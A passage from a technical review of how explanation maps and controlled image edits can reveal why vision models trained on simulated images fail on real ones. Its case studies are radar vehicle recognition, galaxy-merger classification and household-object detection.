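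Finding out whether a difference matters requires testing the task model. Pasios and Nikolaidis took a frozen network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene and ran it on CARLA pictures from the same town. Its score, which measures overlap with the correct labels, was 28.2 on the original pictures and 34.6 on the restyled ones, so the restyling removed some differences that affected this network. They also trained new networks on each kind of picture and tested them on Cityscapes. The network trained on original pictures scored 16.5 and the one trained on restyled pictures scored 30.2, compared with 51.5 for a network trained on Cityscapes itself. The gain from restyling was large for roads, from 28 to 85, but small for cars, from 33 to 38. Because restyling changes materials, lighting and sky together, these scores don't confirm that any particular region on the Grad-CAM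 maps was responsible.

*FakeSegment*, proposed by Aleksandrov, Kniaz and colleagues (2025) in *Visualization of unrealistic details in synthetic images using feature maps*, is closer to the task model. It runs simulated and real images through an object detector called SSD, compares the activations in the detector's intermediate layers, and highlights the parts of the simulated images where the activations differ. It won't highlight differences that don't affect these activations. But later layers may discard a difference that earlier ones register, so a highlighted detail may still have no effect on the detections. The paper describes the method and a plan for evaluating it but reports no measurements, so it is unclear how well it works.

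A domain classifier can also miss a harmful cue. Suppose the same ten kinds of ground appear equally often in simulated and measured images, but only the simulator pairs each kind with one vehicle. The classifier cannot then tell simulated images from measured ones by the ground alone. It would have to learn which combinations of vehicle and ground occur, which is much harder than spotting a texture. Checking how well the ground predicts the vehicle in each set of images would reveal the problem directly.

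### Editing the image

The edit in step 5 tests whether the model uses the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by cutting the source tag out of horse pictures and pasting it onto a photograph of a car. Trying both removal and insertion is worthwhile, because removing one cue may change nothing if the model can use a redundant one.

Any edit also introduces changes that nobody intended, such as a seam or an unfamiliar texture. Safaei and colleagues found that DFF rose steadily as they added a stronger and stronger patch to generated images, but they did not count this as proof of a cue, because any disturbance of the image moves the measure. A control edit helps to separate the two effects. Let $T(x)$ be the image without the cue, and $C(x)$ a copy with an equally large change that leaves the cue in place. The average difference

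$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(C(x)) - f(T(x))\big]$$

estimates the effect of the cue itself. If a network's score for the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the engineer erases a bright border, and to 0.8 when the engineer alters an equally large strip elsewhere, the border accounts for about 0.4 of the drop of 0.5.

With paired images, the engineer can take the replacement from the other image of the pair. *SIM2REALVIZ* (Jaunet, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes a visual tool based on this idea, for a robot that works out its position from a single picture. The robot's network takes an image with colour and depth and outputs two coordinates and a viewing angle. The researchers trained it on 60,000 images rendered from a three-dimensional scan of an office building, then tested it on a real robot in the same building, using a laser scanner to measure the robot's true position.

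The tool offers three maps for each pair. One shows which regions contribute to the prediction, in the manner of Grad-CAM. Another shows where the network's last feature maps differ between the simulated and the measured image. For the third, the program replaces one 40-by-40-pixel patch of the measured image at a time with the same patch from the simulated image, and checks whether the prediction improves. With $m_k$ as the occlusion mask for patch $k$, $y$ as the true position and $e$ as the error, the gain from patch $k$ is

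$$G_k = e\big(f(x_r), y\big) - e\big(f(m_k \odot x_r + (1-m_k)\odot x_s), y\big).$$

A large positive gain means both that the network uses something in that patch and that the measured image lacks it or shows it differently. The program can swap colour and depth separately, which narrows down the cause. But a swap changes everything in the patch, so the engineer still has to work out which feature was responsible. If the two images are poorly aligned, the swap will also introduce errors.

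Jaunet and colleagues also project the maps onto a floor plan and sum them over many images. A few places in the building stood out on the map of feature differences. At one, the scan contained a bicycle that was no longer there when the robot drove past, and at another, the simulator had rendered a fire extinguisher badly. The team deleted the objects at two such places from the simulator, rendered 60,000 new images and trained a new network, after which the two places no longer stood out. This does not prove that the overall difference shrank, because the tool rescales each map to its own range, and the team reports no accuracy for the new network.

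Some causes of error are not confined to one region of an image. One version of the network placed most measured images in the left half of the building, wherever the robot really was. Jaunet and colleagues used sliders to adjust the images' brightness and contrast while watching the predictions. Darkening the images pushed the predictions further left. Making every measured image 15 percent brighter spread the predictions more evenly and improved overall performance by 1.5 percent. The small gain suggests that brightness was only a minor cause of the errors, but the adjustment revealed an effect that none of the patch-based maps could have located.

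### Working without paired images

Both DFF and the patch swap need paired images, which are rare outside projects that set out to copy a real place. Poor pairs inflate the distances, because a car missing from one image changes the map even if the simulator is accurate. Safaei and colleagues mention the nearest neighbour, the most similar measured image, as a substitute. Their formal definition is even looser, because a simulated image passes if at least one measured image of the same kind of scene has similar pixels, outputs and maps. A large collection may contain such an image by chance, so a pass means less as the collection grows.

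Averages over groups are usually a better substitute. An engineer can compute each region's share of the map, or the importance of each class of object, for all simulated and all measured images and compare the two averages. The groups should contain similar scenes, such as the same vehicle types at similar distances and angles. Otherwise a difference in content will look like a difference in how the model works. Averaging can hide a cue that appears in only a tenth of the images, so it helps to look at the spread of values as well, or to group similar maps automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their aeroplane pictures.

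Several other checks don't need paired images. A domain classifier works with two unrelated collections, and an engineer can brighten, blur or add noise to measured images without simulated counterparts. The simulator can also produce a different kind of pair by rendering the same vehicle from the same angle with and without the suspected cue, changing nothing else. Running the frozen model on both images shows whether it uses the cue, and neither image contains a seam or artificial fill. The engineer can then check whether measured images contain the cue, and these need not show the same scenes.

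## Radar target recognition: simulated training, measured testing

Radar is a good field for trying these checks because a public dataset pairs simulated and measured images of the same ten vehicles. Radar researchers also know of a related problem with purely measured images, where networks recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them. Explanation maps can highlight the ground whether a network was trained on simulated or measured images. But a network trained only on simulated images cannot have learned the peculiarities of the measured ground, so evidence for one problem is not evidence for the other.

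### How a radar image forms

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite sends radio pulses to one side. A computer combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path as if one very long antenna had collected them, which gives a much sharper image than the actual antenna could. "Synthetic" describes that imaginary antenna, not the image, which a physical sensor records. Each pixel's brightness shows the strength of the echo from one small patch of the scene.

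Metal surfaces act much like mirrors at radar wavelengths. A flat side plate reflects the pulse away from the radar unless it faces the radar squarely, but a corner where three plates meet sends a strong echo back over a wide range of angles. A vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright scattering points with little outline. The pattern changes with the azimuth, the horizontal angle from which the radar views the vehicle. It also depends on small details such as an open hatch, because the wavelength in the data discussed here is only about 3 centimetres.

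The vehicle's shadow falls on the side away from the radar. If the radar beam points at an angle $\theta$ below the horizontal (the depression angle), a vehicle of height $h$ on flat ground casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$. For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, that is 9.3 metres at 15 degrees and 8.2 metres at 17 degrees. The shadow therefore carries information about the vehicle's height and shape, although it contains almost no echo.

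The surrounding clutter looks grainy even where the ground is uniform. One pixel covers many blades of grass and small stones, and its brightness is the magnitude of the sum of their echoes,

$$\Big|\sum_k a_k e^{i\phi_k}\Big|,$$

where $a_k$ is the strength of an echo and $\phi_k$ its phase, which depends on the exact distance to the radar. Some sums add up and others cancel. The resulting grain is called speckle. With many similar scatterers and random phases, the standard deviation of the brightness is $\sqrt{4/\pi - 1}$ times its mean, or about 52 percent. A simulator that makes the ground too dark will therefore also make it too smooth.

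Some radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and these delayed echoes land on pixels outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021) that such echoes contain information about the vehicle's three-dimensional structure. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) A network that responds to pixels beside the vehicle may therefore be using legitimate evidence rather than clutter.

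### Clutter cues in measured images

Most work on this task uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military dataset from the 1990s that shows vehicles on flat grassland at a resolution of 30 centimetres. In the standard test, developers train a network on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 images at 15 degrees. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, note that the two sets show the same vehicles in the same places. A network can therefore classify a test image correctly by recognising the ground.

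Radar specialists have long known about this weakness. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, traces the finding to papers from 2004 and 2005, in which Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods exploited the shared clutter. Later researchers tried to measure how much each part of the image matters.

Belloni and colleagues took a frozen AlexNet that classified 98 percent of the MSTAR test images correctly and blacked out every combination of target, shadow and clutter in its input images.

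| Visible regions | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Removing the clutter hurt recognition almost as much as removing the vehicle, but part of this effect may come from filling the removed area with black. Blacking out a shadow changes the image little, while a black background is unlike anything in the training set. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge this for the shadow and suggest filling the gaps with artificial clutter.

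Accuracy also varied widely between vehicles, which the averages don't show. The network recognised the ZSU anti-aircraft gun from the target alone in 99 percent of images, but the T72 tank in only 16 percent. With target and clutter together, it reached 94 percent on the T72. It recognised the ZIL truck from clutter alone in 97 percent of images. This suggests that the network relies on a background cue, but Belloni and colleagues mention that it may instead choose the ZIL whenever it is uncertain.

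They also rotated all images of each vehicle so that it always faced the same way, moved a black square across them, and recorded the accuracy for each position. Accuracy usually fell most when the square covered the turret or cabin. For the BRDM2 and BTR70 armoured vehicles, covering the background reduced accuracy more than covering the vehicle. For the ZIL, no position affected accuracy much, perhaps because the network could use one part of the image when another was missing.

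The Shapley study by Li and colleagues, which found that clutter supplied 27 to 50 percent of the total contributions, also looked for the property of the clutter responsible. They suspected the signal-to-clutter ratio,

$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean brightness of target}}{\text{mean brightness of clutter}},$$

measured in decibels. It varied from one vehicle type to another, and it varied in nearly the same way in the training and test images. To break the link, they drew a new ratio $\text{SCR}'$ at random between 11 and 14 decibels for each image and multiplied the clutter by $\alpha = 10^{(\text{SCR}-\text{SCR}')/20}$. An image with a ratio of 17 decibels and a new value of 12, for example, gets clutter that is 1.78 times as bright.

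Clutter's share of the contributions fell after this change, which supports the suspicion, but the larger networks still relied on clutter. Li and colleagues attribute this to the clutter's texture, which the multiplication leaves intact. Their study is the closest that radar research has come to naming a specific cue and testing it by intervention, but the cue comes from how the measured images were collected, not from a simulator.

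Shaya trained a new ConvNeXt network on each kind of masked image, rather than masking parts of an image for a frozen network. The mask was a square around the vehicle, always the same size within a test so that its size could not reveal the vehicle type. He did this for MSTAR and for ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicle models, recorded in five kinds of surroundings at depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees.

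| What the network receives | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR targets alone, the frozen network tested by Belloni and colleagues reached 34 percent accuracy, while Shaya's network, retrained on such images, reached 98.5 percent. Retraining shows how much usable information a region contains. Masking the input to a frozen network measures how well that network performs without the rest of the image, but the score also includes errors caused by the unfamiliar fill. The crops differed too, since Shaya's squares kept some ground around the vehicle and Belloni and colleagues followed its outline. An engineer diagnosing an existing model needs the frozen test,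 despite the problem with the fill.

In the last column, the networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in factory, urban and woodland surroundings. Removing the background from both training and test images raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent. The background, which had helped in familiar surroundings, reduced accuracy in these new ones. Accuracy was still low without it, so most of the loss has some other cause.

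The 63.3 percent should be treated with some caution because the official split of ATRNet-STAR assigns images to training and test sets at random. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so the network may partly be recognising the same patch of ground from a slightly different direction. A long shadow can also extend beyond the square, but this is probably a minor factor, since shadows would help in new surroundings too, where the background alone gave only 6.9 percent.

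Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored almost the same on whole images as the ConvNeXt, which had been pre-trained on photographs, but was 4 to 6 points more accurate when the vehicle was removed. Pre-training on radar images evidently did not stop SARATR-X from using the ground to classify images.

In another experiment, Shaya tested the effect of gaps in a training set, which developers often propose to fill with simulated images. Thirty vehicle types had training images at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognised those ten types in 9.0 percent of images, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at that angle. It assigned nearly 90 percent of their images to the thirty types it had seen at 60 degrees. Shaya concludes that the look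 of the angle had become a class cue. If a developer simulated only the missing images, the look of the simulator could also become a cue, as generator traces did in the study of authenticity stickers.

### Pairs of simulated and measured images

The Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, or SAMPLE, pairs measured images from the MSTAR campaign with simulated ones. It covers ten military vehicles, five of which are also in the standard ten-vehicle MSTAR set. The usual training set contains 806 pairs at elevation angles of 14 to 16 degrees, and the test set contains 539 pairs at 17 degrees. (The elevation angle, measured from the ground, equals the depression angle, measured from the radar.) Researchers typically train on the simulated images in the training set and test on the measured images in the test set.

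According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the developers wanted each simulated image to differ as little as possible from its measured counterpart. They repaired computer models of the vehicles from the MSTAR programme and adjusted doors, hatches and equipment to match photographs and notes from the day of the measurement. They also copied the radar's settings and image-formation method. Some differences remained. The simulated ground is flat, evenly rough and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several types of soil. Real vehicles have dents and dirt. The simulation also uses approximate formulas for the radar waves because an exact calculation would take too long.

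The developers trained a network on the measured images, then plotted its internal features for both the measured and simulated images, placing images with similar features close together. Simulated and measured images of the same vehicle mostly formed separate groups next to each other. The network therefore responded differently to the two kinds of image even when the vehicle and viewing angle were the same. The plot does not show which property of the images caused the separation.

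The close match between the simulated and measured vehicles in SAMPLE makes diagnosis easier. If a simulated tank had the wrong turret, that error alone could explain a difference between two explanation maps. In SAMPLE, the main suspected causes are differences in the ground and in the finer physics of the echoes.

### Training on the simulated half of SAMPLE

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021, *IEEE Journal of Selected Topics in Applied Earth Observations and Remote Sensing*) examines how well a network can perform on SAMPLE without any measured training images. Inkawhich and colleagues found it hard to learn features from the simulated images that also worked on measured ones. They attributed this to differences between the two kinds of image and the very small number of training images.

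SAMPLE's developers noted obvious discrepancies between the ground in its simulated and measured images. A background shared by all vehicles cannot reveal the label by itself, but it could still lead the network to rely on a cue that works only in simulation. For example, a faint echo beside a vehicle may be typical of that vehicle type and stand out against the simple simulated ground, but real clutter can hide it. Alternatively, the network may have learned nothing wrong but respond unpredictably to real clutter because its training images contained none.

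Inkawhich and colleagues kept the simulated images and changed the training. They used these techniques, alone and in combination:

- Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels of the training images.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen internal units during training, so the network cannot depend on any single one.
- Label smoothing asks the network for a little less than full certainty.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels.
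- A cosine loss rewards the direction of the network's output and ignores its size.
- Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error.

Camus and colleagues list the resulting accuracies for ResNet18, a common convolutional network. The plain version scored 63.8 percent. Noise and dropout together raised accuracy to 88.3 percent, and adding label smoothing raised it to 91.1 percent. Inkawhich and colleagues passed 95 percent by also averaging the predictions of several networks.

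The large gain from noise and dropout is consistent with the simulated ground having caused the problem. Noise makes the ground grainier, which would hide faint cues there and get the network used to rougher clutter. However, the noise also altered the vehicles, and the team added dropout at the same time, so the gain does not show which change helped or why.

Inkawhich and colleagues used saliency maps (another name for explanation maps) and an analysis of internal features, and found that the improved networks represented simulated and measured images more similarly. This is evidence that the networks' responses changed as a whole, but it does not identify a specific cue found only in simulated images, because a different training method changes many features at once.

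SAMPLE's paired simulated and measured images would make it fairly easy to change only the ground. An engineer could cut each image into two parts, the vehicle with its shadow and the remaining ground, and swap parts within each pair. Let $A_{vg}$ be a frozen network's accuracy when the vehicle comes from source $v$ and the ground from source $g$, where each source is either simulated ($s$) or measured ($m$). Then $A_{ss} - A_{sm}$ is the loss from measured ground alone, and $A_{ss} - A_{ms}$ is the loss from measured vehicles alone. If the network scored 99 percent on fully simulated images, 60 percent with measured ground and 95 percent with measured vehicles, the ground would be the main problem. Some of the loss could come from the seam between the two parts, so the engineer should also paste simulated vehicles onto ground from other simulated images to measure the seam's effect.

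### Explanation maps of networks trained on simulated radar images

Researchers used explanation maps to study such networks before these training methods appeared. In *Investigating the saliency of SAR image chips*, Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020) trained and tested their networks on simulated images and used maps to check whether the networks responded to the vehicle. Such a test can reveal that a network depends on the simulated ground, but not whether the evidence the network uses also exists in measured images.

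In 2022, Melzer, Severa and Vineyard of Sandia National Laboratories raised the accuracy on SAMPLE to 99.26 percent, which would mean four errors on 539 test images. *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks* describes how they used a simple network and combined many ways of altering the training images with other improvements. They also applied several saliency methods and surveyed how much performance varied between training runs on simulated images, which affects how far one can trust the diagnosis of a single network. The accuracies from these years are mainly a historical record of rapid progress on one benchmark, and are weak evidence of how accurate current networks are on new vehicles and places.

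In a second Sandia study, *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues compared the explanation maps themselves. They trained six networks on unaltered simulated images from SAMPLE. On measured images, the networks scored between 87.3 and 94.0 percent, far above the 63.8 percent of the plain ResNet18, which was also trained on unaltered simulated images. The networks and training recipes differed, so the drop in accuracy from simulated to measured images depends on more than the simulator.

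The team computed nine kinds of map for 400 images and tested the maps in several ways. One measure, faithfulness correlation, checks whether the pixels with high scores really affect the output. It picks random sets of pixels $S$, replaces them to get an image $x_S$, and computes

$$\text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} M_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_S)\Big),$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the map's score for pixel $i$. A value near 1 means that the scores predict the drop in output well. Other measures test whether similar images get similar maps, whether a few pixels hold most of the total, and whether the map changes when one asks about a different class.

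No method did best throughout. Maps from the absolute gradient had low faithfulness for all six networks but concentrated their scores on few pixels. Deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's layers backwards, appeared faithful only for the two EfficientNets. Feature ablation, which blanks out 3-by-3-pixel patches, appeared faithful for every network, partly because it works like the faithfulness measure, which also replaces pixels and records the change in output. Bauer and colleagues recommend using several methods and measures together.

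They then asked whether the maps concentrated on the target or on the shadow. One of their measures is the fraction of the map's $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a region of $n$ pixels. If a vehicle covers 600 pixels and 480 of the top 600 are on it, the value is 0.8. The maps of VGG16, one of the two largest networks, clearly concentrated more on the target than on the shadow. The difference was smaller for MNASNet, one of the smallest networks. Yet the two networks had similar accuracies, 93.8 and 89.5 percent.

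The shadow results are hard to trust. Bauer and colleagues warn that many of their methods use a black baseline and so assign no importance to a black shadow. They consider deconvolution, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input better suited to shadows, but multiplying by the input also assigns no importance to black pixels.

A more serious gap for finding simulator-only cues is that the study's measurements covered only the target and shadow, while SAMPLE's two halves differ most visibly in the ground. The study also did not compare maps of simulated images with maps of measured ones. It shows that networks with similar accuracy can have different maps, but it identifies no cue that the simulator created. One precise lead is that all nine maps of VGG16 highlighted a single bright point on the M35 truck, apparently at the tip of the vehicle. An engineer could check whether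 the point is equally bright in measured images and erase it to see whether the network's answer changes.

### Simulated vehicles that do not match the measured ones

Camus and colleagues suspected that the high accuracies on SAMPLE depended on how closely its simulations copy the measured scenes. In practice, nobody can adjust a simulated tank's hatches to match someone else's vehicle. SAMPLE also covers only azimuths from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out direct views of the front, side and rear. Its developers shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing the vehicle in advance.

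The narrow range of elevation angles also helps, since the test images lie just one degree outside the training range. In Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR, with a fixed number of training images, networks scored 71 to 89 percent at the depression angles they had trained on. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. These networks trained on measured images, so a change of viewing angle lowers accuracy even when no simulated data is involved.

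Camus and colleagues first made the SAMPLE test slightly more realistic by using the measured images before alignment and adding images of other T72 tanks and BMP2 troop carriers, whose equipment differed from that of the simulated ones. The best method from Inkawhich and colleagues had scored 91 percent on the original test images, but none of their methods scored more than 49 percent on the new ones. The team changed alignment and vehicles together, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

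They then built a training set with MOCEM, a radar simulator developed for the French defence ministry. They reproduced the sensor accurately, because a user would know its properties, but took one model of each vehicle from the internet and did not try to reproduce the ground. The models had many errors. The bulldozer's blade was raised instead of lying on the ground, the T72's turret pointed the wrong way, and a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun had the properties of metal. The simulated images covered all azimuths. They tested on standard MSTAR images at 15 degrees, including the other T72 and BMP2 variants.

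The table compares ResNet18 networks trained by the same methods on the two simulated datasets. The random shifts in the last column move each training image by up to five pixels in each direction.

| Training method | SAMPLE, original test | SAMPLE, altered test | MOCEM, tested on MSTAR | MOCEM with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.8% | 33.6% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
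| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 46.9% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Mixup, noise and dropout | 90.3% | 49.2% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 47.9% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

Noise and dropout brought the largest gain on SAMPLE but made results worse on MOCEM. They may compensate for something missing from SAMPLE's simulated ground that the MOCEM images, with their own sensor noise and clutter, already contained. If so, part of the success on SAMPLE came from correcting a flaw in that dataset. All the networks trained normally on the MOCEM images, and the training results showed no sign of the failure on measured images.

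Some of the loss comes from differences between individual vehicles of the same type rather than from simulation. Camus and colleagues also trained a network on measured MSTAR images of just one T72 and one BMP2. Its accuracy fell from 93.4 percent on the T72 used in training to 71.6 percent on other T72s, and from 80.5 to 67.7 percent for the BMP2s. When a simulation-trained network fails on measured T72s, an engineer should therefore first check whether those tanks are the same ones that were simulated.

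To improve the MOCEM results, the team varied the simulated images as widely as possible, a technique called domain randomisation. Each time the network received an image, a program chose a new resolution, ground brightness, ground texture, noise level and vehicle position, and randomly deleted half of the brightest points on the vehicle. Together with adversarial training, a larger network and averaged predictions, this raised accuracy on MSTAR to 75.3 percent. The same method scored 80.2 percent on the BMP2 and 77.2 percent on the T72, better than the network trained on other measured vehicles of those types. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because the network trained on measured images was a much simpler one from 2015 without the added techniques.

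When the team tested parts of the method separately, two simulator settings had especially large effects on accuracy: the vehicle's position and the brightness of the ground. Randomly shifting the vehicle was enough alone to raise the plain ResNet18's accuracy from 23.5 to 43.1 percent. That result used a ground level of −15 decibels, close to the MSTAR average. With the ground at −20 decibels, about a third as much power, and everything else unchanged, accuracy was 25.5 percent.

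These are the clearest results in radar about which simulator settings cause errors, and the team obtained them by retraining, without explanation maps. Neither setting is strictly a simulator-only cue, because position and ground brightness were the same for every vehicle type and could not predict the label by themselves. They may have let the network depend on something else, such as bright points at exact pixel positions or faint echoes that real clutter hides. Camus and colleagues planned to use explanation tools next to find out which features the network needs.

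## Evidence from astronomy, robotics and object recognition

Researchers in other fields have also used explanation maps to examine networks trained on simulations. They measured accuracy on whole test sets, but nearly all of their maps come from a few images. The maps are therefore much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

### Merging galaxies

Simulations help astronomers train models to find merging galaxies in survey images because a simulation records which galaxies merge, whereas people have to judge telescope images by appearance. In *DeepMerge II*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) made two images of each of 8,120 merging and 7,306 other galaxies from Illustris-1, a simulation of the universe. Both had telescope blur, and one also had random sky noise. The team trained a small convolutional network called DeepMerge on the images without noise and tested it on both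 kinds. All the images were simulated, so any loss of accuracy on the noisy ones had to come from the noise.

Accuracy fell from 85 percent on clean images to 58 percent on noisy ones. The network found only 8 percent of the mergers in the noisy images, so it classified almost every galaxy as a non-merger. (If it found only 8 percent, accuracy should be about 51 percent, so one of these figures is probably wrong.) Yet for a randomly chosen pair of one noisy merger and one noisy non-merger, the network gave the merger the higher score 74 percent of the time. The scores still partly distinguished mergers from non-mergers, but the noise had pushed most of them to the non-merger side, much as the constant value of −3 did in the two-feature example.

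The team then used domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled images of one kind and unlabelled images of another so that it computes similar features for both. One version penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $u_s$ and $u_t$ are the network's features for a clean and a noisy image, this is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(u_s,u_s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u_s,u_t)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u_t,u_t')], \qquad k(u,u') = e^{-\lVert u-u'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

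where a prime marks a second image of the same kind. The function $k$ measures similarity, so $D$ is zero when features are as similar across the two kinds of image as within each kind. In practice the team added up several such functions with different widths $\sigma$. Another version, adversarial training, adds a domain classifier and trains the network to produce features that this classifier cannot tell apart.

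| Training of DeepMerge | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85% | 58% |
| With MMD | 87% | 77% |
| With adversarial training | 87% | 79% |

A larger network, ResNet18, improved from 60 to at most 75 percent on noisy images.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the clean and noisy images of one merging galaxy. Without adaptation, the map of the clean image highlighted the galaxy's outskirts, and the map of the noisy image highlighted the noise. After training with MMD, both maps highlighted the bright centre.

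Astronomers expect a merger to leave clumps and asymmetries in a galaxy's outskirts, so the network had apparently learned a real feature of merging galaxies. It could use that feature only in the clean simulated images because noise hides such faint detail.

This explanation is plausible, but the maps of one galaxy can't confirm it. The team did not measure how often the highlighted area moved in the roughly 3,000 test images. The maps also show only the evidence for "merger", while the network's usual mistake was to answer "non-merger". Since the two images of each galaxy match exactly, it would be easy to edit them to test the explanation. Adding noise only to the empty sky would show whether the network responds to the noise itself, and adding it only to the galaxy's outskirts would show how much the loss of faint detail matters.

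The same team also tested the network on real telescope images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which volunteers had labelled. DeepMerge scored 92 percent on simulated images and 50 percent on real ones, which is no better than guessing. MMD alone raised the score on real images only to 53 percent. Starting from the network already adapted to noise and then using MMD gave 83 percent on simulated images and 69 percent on real ones. The simulated training set came from only 44 mergers, which the researchers rotated, mirrored and zoomed to get 3,000 images. They appear to have done this before setting test images aside, so copies of one galaxy may have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the 92 percent.

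The paper shows explanation maps of several mergers for these networks. On simulated images, the outskirts counted towards "merger" and the centre towards "non-merger". On real images, the pattern was reversed before adaptation and resembled the simulated one afterwards. Noise is probably not the only cause of the reversal, because most of the real mergers had two bright cores, while many simulated ones had already settled into a single galaxy.

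In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images from a newer simulation, TNG50, to classify real SDSS galaxies as elliptical, spiral or irregular. Domain adaptation raised accuracy on the real images from 46.8 to 87.3 percent. But spirals were much more common than the other types, and a score that weights all three types equally rose only from 0.298 to 0.626 out of 1. Before adaptation, simulated and real galaxies could be told apart perfectly from the network's features, and afterwards hardly better than chance. Brauer and colleagues computed no explanation maps, so it is unclear which parts of the galaxies the adapted network uses.

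### Household objects with planted defects

Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues reversed the usual investigation in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (2023). They started with a simulation that closely matched reality, added known defects and measured the damage.

They worked with 20 household objects, such as a mug, a drill and a cereal box, and bought 16 of them. They photographed each object about 100 times on a table, and reproduced the table, room and lighting in a renderer. For each version of the simulation they rendered 1,000 images per object and trained the same detector ten times. The defects were ones that often occur when software builds a 3D model from photographs:

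- *Dim light* reduces the room's light to 50 or 10 percent.
- *Baked light* gives the objects harsh lighting from a different place.
- *Holes* remove parts of an object's surface.
- *Texture blur* smears or doubles the printed surface.
- *Mesh noise* makes the object's surface bumpy and deformed.

They tested every detector on their own matched photographs and on two existing collections, one of single objects in everyday places and one of videos showing several objects that partly hide each other. The table gives mean average precision out of 100, averaged over the ten training runs.

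| Simulated training images | Matched photographs | Everyday places | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 82 | 67 | 38 |
| Dim light, 50% / 10% | 82 / 81 | 66 / 66 | 39 / 38 |
| Baked light | 73 | 63 | 34 |
| Holes, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 80 / 80 | 61 / 58 / 55 | 34 / 31 / 27 |
| Texture blur, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | 82 / 70 / 71 | 65 / 41 / 45 | 37 / 23 / 28 |
| Mesh noise, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | 81 / 69 / 66 | 61 / 34 / 20 | 36 / 24 / 19 |

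A detector trained on the matched photographs scored 87.6, so the defect-free simulation came close to real training data. Strong mesh noise lowered the score most in all three tests. The worst holes lowered it by 11 to 12 points in two of the tests, so Sudhakar and colleagues' view that holes are a minor problem is true only for the matched photographs. A developer who checked a simulator only against a carefully matched scene would have missed that drop.

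The averages do not show how much the results differed between objects. Baked light lowered the pudding box's score from 84 to 5, because the detector nearly always labelled it as the gelatin box. Mesh noise at level 3 lowered the pitcher's score from 90 to 5, and the detector most often misclassified it as the coffee can, which has a similar shape and colour.

*Supplementary Materials for "Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins"* limits its Grad-CAM analysis to the pitcher. The detector trained with strong mesh noise relied on the top of the pitcher. Detectors trained without defects, or with other defects, relied on the handle and scored at least 90. The researchers conclude that the noise made the detector rely on the wrong part.

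This may well be right, since a handle is a sensible way to tell a pitcher from a can. Each object may have kept the same deformed surface in all its renderings, so the model could have learned to identify it by bumps that the real object doesn't have. The study did not test this, for instance by smoothing the bumps in simulated images or covering the handle in photographs.

Scores also varied widely between training runs, which is another reason for caution. For the pitcher under level 3 noise, the mean over ten runs was 4.67 and the standard deviation 14.78. Since scores can't be negative, nine runs must have scored about 0 and one about 47. At level 2, the mean was 9.26 and the standard deviation 28.24, so one run must have scored about 90, as high as the defect-free detectors, while the rest scored close to 0. The same training images usually led to failure on the pitcher, but not always,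 so a map from one run does not show what the other nine learned.

The damage also largely disappeared when half the training images had no defect and half had level 3 noise. Training on that mixture gave scores of 82 on the matched photographs, 64 in everyday places and 36 on the videos. More recent detectors trained without any real images have also done well, including the industrial-parts detectors that Araya-Martinez and colleagues described in 2026.

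### Cats and dogs

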